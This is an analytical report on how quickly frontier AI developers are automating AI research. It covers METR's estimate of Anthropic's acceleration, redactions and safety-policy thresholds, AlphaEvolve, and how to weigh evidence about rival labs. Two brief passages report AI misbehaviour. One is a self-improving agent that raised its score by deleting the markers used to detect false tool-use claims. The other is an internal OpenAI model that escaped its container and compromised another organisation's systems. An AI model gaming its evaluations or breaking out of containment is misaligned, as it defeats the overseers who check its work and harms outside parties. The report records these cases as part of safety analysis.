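Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Like METR's time horizons, the estimate may be a poor guide to open-ended research.

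The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The combined score can track progress for years because it stays useful after models get nearly everything right on any single test. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, it could date them by when most employees gained access.

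The scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark analysis therefore makes some acceleration likely, but it can't establish a doubling.

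METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of its apparent acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the estimate across all developers is the misleading one. A rival would draw different conclusions from each explanation.

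Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Including the newer internal models makes that explanation much harder to sustain. It also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its latest Haiku model. A competitor relying on public releases would have had good reason to think that Anthropic was not speeding up.

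METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and it thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

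Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. Brinsa describes one researcher who said colleagues now tried far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

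Staff working twelve times faster and progress only doubling in speed are less contradictory than they look. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the doubling and infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The calculation divides progress between more training compute and better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all the extra speed. To double the overall rate of progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

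Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping the new pace takes increasing effort.

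The estimate of ten is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support for either number, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and employees voting with emoji may easily have overestimated. The calculation does show why a company-level doubling would be a large change. Ten times the labour means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved an equal speed-up by hiring any number of people.

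### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to strike any non-public information from METR's assessment. In return, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

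These terms were better for readers than those of a smaller METR review two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but METR had based the earlier review solely on one of Anthropic's own reports. METR had wider access for the later review and learned more, but Anthropic kept it from publishing much more of what it learned because the material was too sensitive.

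Two of the redactions affect the main conclusions. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI had caused most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a point Lorica (2026) emphasises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The case for expecting research to keep speeding up depends heavily on that finding, which outsiders cannot check.

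Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible, since a rival would value a record of which changes improved training. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding almost any good evidence about its research, and no outsider can test whether it withheld only the sensitive details.

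METR recorded the argument without endorsing it and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public evidence is compatible with a small acceleration or a large one, so a reader who accepts the estimate of "about twice" must trust METR's interpretation of the private evidence. METR's independence and its willingness to report the 1.4 figure are reasons for some trust. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Full publication would have let others interpret the evidence themselves, though it might not have settled the matter.

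Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. If Congress kept it secret, public officials could see the evidence without competitors getting it.

### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough to use. In the February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it. The report relied on a small employee survey with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

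METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much of Anthropic's February report relied on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's own evaluations had helped persuade it that the report's conclusion was right anyway. Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response to the criticism.

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered February to July. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. One reason was that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models now did too well on them for the tests to show further improvement. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was going.

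Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) carried the same message on the day the report appeared, and most readers who saw only the public version would come away with it too.

METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators of acceleration. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

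Anthropic's public sentence accurately summarized its best guess, but the company should also have disclosed that it considered the opposite plausible. Readers had a particular reason to want to know how close Anthropic thought it was to a doubling, because its safety policy treats that as the point at which an early warning applies. In most other contexts the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be trivial, and nobody can measure it with uncertainty this large.

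### When did Anthropic cross its threshold?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of AI capability to required safeguards. Its thresholds are the capabilities or rates of progress that trigger further duties. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy since February.

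The policy calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses it when both of these conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The doubling is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

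The first condition depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had already begun rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning increased. If AI was not yet contributing much to research then, Anthropic must double the faster pace that followed. METR's comparison period started in March 2024, so its estimate of about two measures Anthropic's current pace against nearly the right baseline.

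In early November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company told TechCrunch its current models had not crossed the threshold but future ones might soon. This position was awkward because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. If Anthropic had expected its next models to double the pace, it would already have crossed the threshold. By writing "may", Anthropic could present this as a possibility without saying that it expected it.

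Three days later METR published its assessment along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by then, a month before Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace.

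Cotra went further the next day and argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and had attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which seems to satisfy both conditions. One objection is that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities, and AI may be advancing more slowly where success is hard to score. Another is that METR's guess is that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times faster, which would fall short if the second condition required AI to cause the whole doubling. But "plausibly attributable", in Cotra's paraphrase, sets a lower bar than that, and her reading is the more natural one.

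On 10 November Anthropic amended its S-1 again to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It did not accept that its existing models had produced this result, or that it should have disclosed it in August.

The wording matters for anyone using the announcement to judge Anthropic's progress, because a crossing based on expectation dates from when the company becomes confident enough about models that outsiders haven't seen, rather than from a measurable change in pace, as one based on observation would. Nearly four months separate the models of 15 July, which METR thought might already have crossed the line, from Anthropic's announcement. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles in slightly less time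 than that.

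## What are Google DeepMind and other developers planning?

In October 2026, a month before Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated research, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work. Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as a major reason for the laboratory's recent progress. Google does not appear to have published a target date for automating its research, as OpenAI has, or an acceleration factor like the one METR estimated for Anthropic. Outsiders have to judge its progress from the report, Kavukcuoglu's statement, some figures on AI-written code and the record of a system called AlphaEvolve.

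### How AlphaEvolve improves code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to write better versions of existing code. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program to score the results. The system then repeats four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve selects earlier versions of the program, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
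2. Gemini models read the prompt and propose changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs each new version and measures how good it is.
4. The new versions join the pool from which AlphaEvolve selects in the next round.

AlphaEvolve needs a good scoring program because it has no other way to distinguish improvements from mistakes. Google DeepMind (2025) said the method was particularly useful in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where progress is easy to measure. A program can time code and check that its output is correct, but nobody can write one that reliably scores a research direction before anyone has tried it. AlphaEvolve can therefore automate much of the building and testing, but people still choose the problem and make it measurable.

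Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the systems that train and run its own AI. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in the company's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the system also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit on Google's AI chips. Human designers checked the change before adding it to a future chip.

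The most direct example of AI improving AI came from Gemini's training, where AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication operation 23% faster and so cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the operation therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous version could not have saved more than that. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run, but a run that used to take 100 days would still take 99. AlphaEvolve's developers called such gains moderate in their 2025 technical paper and said that the feedback loop for improving the next version took months.

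A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a much wider range of uses, including physics and electricity grids. daily.dev's summary of the update, *AlphaEvolve Gemini-powered coding agent scaling impact across fields*, lists further savings in Google's infrastructure, including a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. Google now sells the system to other companies, and the payments company Klarna used it to train one kind of model twice as fast.

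These results show that AlphaEvolve's method works in more settings, not that it has taken over more of the research process. Someone still has to supply each problem and a way to score the answers. Selling the tool reduces whatever private advantage Google gets from it.

### From Hassabis's caution to Kavukcuoglu's claim

When Hassabis discussed self-improvement at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them", according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. This is different from recursive self-improvement, although Axios treats the two as the same. A model that keeps learning after its release might get better at handling a customer's accounts without getting any better at designing its successor.

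Axios connects the idea to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go in 2017. AlphaZero could play a huge number of games because a computer can always check which moves are legal and who has won. Hassabis warned that the real world was "way messier, way more complicated than the game". On a panel with Amodei at the same meeting, he said it remained to be seen whether AI could complete the self-improvement loop without a human.

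Hassabis stopped running DeepMind on 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist in a reorganisation that, according to the news site Forkast, gave DeepMind a more product-focused mandate. Google's most recent statement on self-improvement therefore came from Kavukcuoglu, in an interview with the Financial Times.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI systems now help researchers choose network designs, tune settings, generate training data and find faults in new models. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop ran by itself,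 and said people would continue to oversee it.

Kavukcuoglu was using the term in its broad sense. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger using it the same way, saying that self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already happening. By that standard, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in 2025 already counted. Google has not made the far bigger claim of full RSI.

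Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. Google has not explained how this control works. It is a modest step if researchers give each agent a fixed allowance for its experiments, but if the agents decide which projects get chips and which must wait, Google has begun to automate one of the hardest parts of research management.

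### Has AI sped up Google's research?

In the October report, Google said it had found no significant overall acceleration in AI research. It also said that AI was automating some components of the work but that "humans remain involved". The finding about automation fits Kavukcuoglu's interview well, but the lack of significant acceleration is harder to reconcile with it.

Timing probably explains little, because the interview and the launch of Argon, the first of the four models, were only about six weeks apart. The release schedule is easier to explain, because the Gemini 4 models make different trade-offs between speed and depth and so could share much of the same underlying research. If AI shortened the testing and debugging of each version, Google could release models more often without making discoveries any faster.

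Kavukcuoglu's claim about quality is more of a problem, because if AI was a major factor in making the models better, progress would presumably have been slower without it. But AI may only have made up for improvements becoming harder to find, without speeding up progress overall, so both statements could be true. A rival would want to know how fast Google would be moving without AI, but couldn't learn that from either statement.

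The two statements also had different purposes. Google's safety framework, like Anthropic's, has a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, so finding a large acceleration would have had consequences for the company. An executive discussing a run of successful products has more reason to emphasise how much AI contributed. Together, these incentives could produce this sort of gap without making either statement false, even if everyone at Google agreed on the facts.

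Outside checking would help, but it seems to have focused on other risks. The October report has separate sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but none for AI research. Anthropic at least let METR examine its internal evidence.

Google has been more open about how much code AI writes. AI's company-wide share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review the AI-written code. Google also said agents and developers together had completed one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier. Like Anthropic's similar figure, the share of code written by AI is weak evidence about the speed of research.

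Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that by September AI was completing 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person had given the AI instructions fewer than three times.

The gap between 91.3% and 11.9% shows how much a measure of automation depends on its definition. The measure doesn't establish Huxiu's inference that people still had to set the direction, make repeated corrections or rewrite core modules in the other 88.1% of cases. Three short messages would disqualify a request, even if the AI did nearly all the work. Conversely, a request would count as fully autonomous even if a person described the change in great detail in a single message. The 11.9% figure also doesn't account for the size or difficulty of the changes, so it is not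 comparable with OpenAI's success rates for tasks of a given length.

Google lets some DeepMind employees use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Decoder. A company can therefore automate more of its research than its own models allow, as long as a rival with a better model is willing to sell it access.

### Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta was building a coding agent and an AI research agent to help improve its Llama models. He guessed that AI would be writing most of the code for this work within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2026 at the latest. His forecast was about coding and was much less ambitious than OpenAI's target for 2028, but the research agent is clear evidence that Meta wanted to automate more than programming.

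Zuckerberg went further in an open letter that July, writing that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and gave no measurements. Eight months later, Transformer reported that Meta had delayed its next model after disappointing internal tests, and that executives had discussed temporarily using Gemini in Meta's products. If Meta's models were behind, the agents it could build from them were behind too. Its 2025 ambitions are therefore a poor guide to how much of its research it had automated by late 2026.

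Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. This is evidence that Microsoft uses AI to write code, but it doesn't show whether the company plans to automate AI research. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who leads Microsoft's own model development, said the company was aiming for what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that people keep within limits and do not give a high degree of autonomy. That aim concerns the systems Microsoft wants to build, and would still allow the company to use a great deal of automation in building them.

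Macrohard is SpaceXAI's closest named project to automating AI research. Musk announced it in August 2025 as a software company run entirely by AI, which could in principle imitate a business such as Microsoft. Agents that could do that would also help write an AI company's code, but Macrohard was aimed at commercial software, so it is only indirect evidence of a plan to automate AI research. Transformer reported in March 2026 that the project had stalled after leadership changes, and that Musk then described it as a joint effort with Tesla.

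### Chinese developers

A developer can use AI in research without planning to automate research. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a disagreement among observers over whether such use is a sign that full automation is coming or a "mundane extension of existing software tools". Chinese developers' technical papers are mostly evidence that they use AI in research, not that they plan to automate it.

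DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own models, to train smaller models. Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a system that generates tools and tasks for a model to practise with, while another model grades the results. Both companies used AI to produce training material that people would otherwise have had to write. Researchers still designed the process, and a company could use either method without planning to build an automated researcher.

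When MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it said the model could handle 30% to 50% of its reinforcement-learning team's workflow, including monitoring experiments, reading logs and fixing code. It also said it expected AI self-improvement to move gradually towards full autonomy. The percentage is the company's own estimate, and the model may be handling the easier parts of the work.

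Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has announced a more general aim. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a three-stage path to superintelligence, ending with AI that improves itself and surpasses people. This makes self-improvement part of Alibaba's official strategy, but Wu did not commit any team to a result by a given time, so his statement is much less informative than a target would be.

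### Start-ups that aim for self-improvement

Some investors are backing companies whose main purpose is self-improving AI. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a Der Spiegel article by Schlak (2026), describes Recursive Superintelligence, whose founders include the computer scientists Richard Socher and Jeff Clune. The company raised more than $650 million within a few months. Its founders want to build an AI that chooses its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round, but they have said little about how they will do this.

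Former Google researchers have started companies with related aims. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who worked on using AI to design Google's chips, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. They want AI to design better chips, which can then train better AI. Investment in these companies shows that interest in this aim extends well beyond the largest developers. It is weaker evidence that the aim is achievable soon, because investors can reasonably bet on an unlikely result if the payoff is large enough.

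Clune is fairly cautious, even though as a founder he has a strong financial incentive to sound optimistic. In July 2026 he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Anthropic's Clark had earlier given at least a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028, only a few months after Clune's two-year date. The two men may have had different systems in mind.

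More than 20 years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct, so newer systems test their changes instead. In 2025 Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and saves the versions that work. Its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, although its language model stayed the same.

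Tests are easier to game than proofs. In one experiment, Clune's team scored the agent on how well it avoided falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a high score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford University before joining OpenAI, told Der Spiegel that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He added that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. AlphaEvolve has both limitations, and doubling the number of agents would not by itself remove either.

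### How the developers compare

A dash in the table means the statements discussed above do not cover the point. The company may still have a plan, or may have disclosed more elsewhere.

| Developer | Stated aim | Published date | Internal data released | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | Agent use, spending and task success rates | OpenAI graded its own results |
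| Anthropic | Expects AI to do more of its research; says full RSI is not inevitable | No target; forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027 | Code share, staff polls and test results | METR had wide access, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Google DeepMind | AI that helps build its successors, with human oversight | None apparent | Code shares, AlphaEvolve's savings and a finding of no significant overall acceleration | None apparent for AI research |
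| Meta | An agent that helps improve its models | Forecast that AI would write most of the code by October 2026 | — | — |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence that people keep within limits | — | AI's share of code in some projects (2025) | — |
| SpaceXAI | A software company run by AI | — | — | — |
| Alibaba | Self-improving AI as the last stage of its strategy | — | — | — |
| MiniMax | Gradual progress towards full autonomy | — | Estimated share of one team's workflow | — |
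| DeepSeek and Moonshot | — | — | Training methods that use AI-generated material | — |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that chooses and answers its own research questions | No target; Clune gives even odds within five years | — | — |

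## How strong is the evidence about a rival's plans?

Most developers have published no date for automating their research, and some have said almost nothing about it. Their competitors still have to plan around them, using evidence that ranges from conference speeches to reports by outside assessors. The most plentiful kinds of evidence tend to be the weakest.

### How far one piece of evidence should move an estimate

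Northgate, a hypothetical company, builds frontier models and has never mentioned automating its research. A rival starts 60% confident that Northgate has a funded automation programme. The rival has some reason to start above 50%, because automating this work would give a company a major competitive edge, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out.

The rival can update its estimate with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

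new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if Northgate has a programme, divided by its probability if it doesn't. Suppose the rival starts with a 60% estimate that the programme exists, which means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. It then learns that Northgate has reserved a large block of chips for experiments that AI agents design, and judges this three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 4.5, a probability of 82%.

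Suppose the rival had instead heard Northgate's chief executive say that AI was changing how the company worked. Executives at companies with no such programme say much the same, so the rival might judge the statement only 1.2 times as likely from a company with the programme as from one without it. The odds would rise to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%.

Hearing the chief executive repeat that speech adds almost no evidence, because someone who has given a speech once will probably give it again whether or not it is true. If the rival heard it five times and multiplied its odds by 1.2 each time, it would mistakenly raise its estimate to 79%, almost as high as the evidence from the chips raised it.

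Even the 82% is only confidence that Northgate has a programme, which might be years from producing anything. Evidence that a company is trying is much easier to find than evidence of when it will succeed.

### Ranking the evidence by how hard it is to fake

Evidence has a high likelihood ratio when a company without a programme would rarely produce it. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence from hardest to easiest to fake. Faking includes choosing flattering figures, which is probably more common than lying. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably swap places.

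| Evidence | What faking it would take | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment with access | Deceiving experts who can question staff and compare records | How fast research is going | The company may remove the reasons for the conclusion |
| Allocation of computing power | Tying up chips that could do useful work | Real priorities | Outsiders rarely see it |
| Securities filings | Risking lawsuits from investors | Strategy, and risks the company takes seriously | Lawyers write them cautiously, and many companies don't file |
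| Staff accounts | Persuading people to risk their jobs or reputations | What insiders believe | One person sees part of a company |
| Hiring and team structure | Paying salaries and moving managers | Which kinds of work are growing | Slow to change, and job adverts alone are cheap |
| Company reports on internal use | Little, if nobody audits them | How much staff rely on AI | The company picks the measures |
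| Executives' statements | Almost nothing | Intentions | They suit whatever the company needs that month |

Computing power is relatively strong evidence of a company's plans because the company would have to give something up to mislead anyone with it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies disclose how much computing power AI agents can use for experiments at their own discretion. A rival would learn more from that figure than from a count of chips, since the same chips could be serving customers. But companies guard this kind of figure. METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to check how much computing power the company gives to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

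Filings are stronger evidence than speeches because investors can sue over material falsehoods in filings. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list anything that might go wrong, so a warning about runaway self-improvement may show that the company expects it or only that its lawyers were being cautious.

Some staff give up much more than others to share their accounts. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Coxon's explanation that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Giving up a job at Anthropic is expensive, so the statement is good evidence of what Coxon believed. But it contains no date or measurement, and both companies already say they are working towards automated research.

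In an open statement, 1,224 employees of frontier companies warned that the companies "could be close to automating AI research". Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, notes that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the statement. Employees take little risk by agreeing publicly with their employer, but the statement is still useful evidence because it would be odd for so many people with inside knowledge to sign a claim they thought absurd.

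Anyone can collect evidence about a company's hiring, though it takes time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions an analysis of 1,604 job postings by Chinese AI laboratories, about which other evidence is scarce. The workshop report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests looking for a company that lays off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists, which could mean that it expects to automate engineering soon but not the choice of what to study. But CSET warns that if agents take over quickly, people could lose their role in the research before any change in hiring shows it.

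Reports on internal use have become more detailed, but remain hard to compare. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in September and 5.7 in November. Anthropic reported that by August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time, and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work (level 4 on Epoch AI's scale), up from less than 1% in February. Both companies use Epoch AI's list of research jobs, but OpenAI publishes success rates and Anthropic publishes degrees of automation, so neither can use the other's figures to tell which of them is ahead.

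The 26% could also conceal what a rival most wants to know about, which is research projects that run almost by themselves. If a company had ten lines of research with ten jobs in each, and AI led 26 of the 100 jobs, AI might lead two or three jobs in every line. Or it might lead every job in two lines, plus six elsewhere, and the company would already have two such projects. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag these projects for this reason.

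Figures that a company publishes for another purpose can reveal the scale of its work. Anthropic has said that one layer of its monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that this is one or two in every thousand. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Anthropic published the figures to describe its safety checks and had little reason to choose them to impress a competitor, so they are better evidence of scale than a boast would be.

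### Why public benchmarks miss internal progress

A competitor might test a rival's products instead of relying on what the rival says. Public benchmarks are cheap to run, repeatable and hard to dispute, but they measure only the models a company has chosen to release.

Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day. The first finished its model a month ago and the second five months ago, and each has since improved its internal models at METR's latest rate, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The first company's best internal model would have a time horizon about 1.2 times that of its public model, and the second company's would be about 2.6 times that of its public model. A benchmark of the public models would show a tie, although the second company's researchers would be working with agents that could handle tasks more than twice as long as the first company's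 agents could.

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and adds that some recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not public. Field describes one of these incidents, in July 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model broke out of its container and compromised another organisation's systems. Such accidents are a poor way for competitors and governments to learn what a company's best model can do.

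The safety reports published with new models don't fill this gap, since each covers a single model at the time of release and not how the company organises its research. A company could also deliberately release a model weaker than its best. One researcher whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. The public scores would then understate the company's position for as long as it did this.

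Public benchmarks omit some models, and they give the least coverage to the research tasks whose automation would matter most to a rival. CSET ranks research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting strategy at the top. Its January 2026 report found several benchmarks for engineering, a few for experiments, and none for proposing ideas or setting strategy. Realistic tests of those two would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep private. If companies published this material, models might learn the answers in training.

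Benchmarks have one advantage over reports on internal use: a jump in scores can give early warning. A model usually becomes able to do a job before a company reorganises around it, and usage figures arrive after the reorganisation.

### What researchers say when they aren't speaking for a company

Interviews can reveal beliefs that corporate statements leave out. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from non-profits, a start-up and large technology companies.

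The 25 interviewees came from three sources. Seven came from searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, including papers by critics. Eight came from workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through personal networks and recommendations, partly through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field sorted the themes by hand, and Claude classified the interviewees' positions for the charts.

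As reported earlier, 20 of the 25 participants placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That shows serious concern among well-informed people, but the 80% figure can't be applied to AI researchers in general. Only about 14% of those invited took part, and people who already worry about self-improving AI had more reason to accept. Searching for authors who write about the subject and asking participants to suggest others who had "thought deeply about this" would also tend to raise the figure.

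The interviewees disagreed about timelines. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Sixteen expressed doubt at some point about whether the improvements would be self-reinforcing. Some of those 16 must also have thought the risk was severe and urgent, since only five of the 25 interviewees did not. The most common reason for doubting a short timeline was that AI might need a breakthrough in an area such as memory, creativity or the ability to judge which hypotheses are true.

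Researchers at the companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. According to Field, interviewees offered three explanations: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, employees see progress exceed expectations first-hand, and the companies have strong incentives to exaggerate. These explanations give reasons both to trust and to doubt insiders, who know more than outsiders but were probably more convinced to begin with.

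Of the 25 interviewees, 17 expected advanced coding or research systems to be increasingly for internal use at companies or governments. A smaller share, the half mentioned earlier, expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, perhaps because this prediction covers fewer kinds of system. Three interviewees thought secrecy would vary by company. Others expected secrets to get out anyway, through leaks or what they described as a culture of boasting about capabilities, and one thought that if a company kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them".

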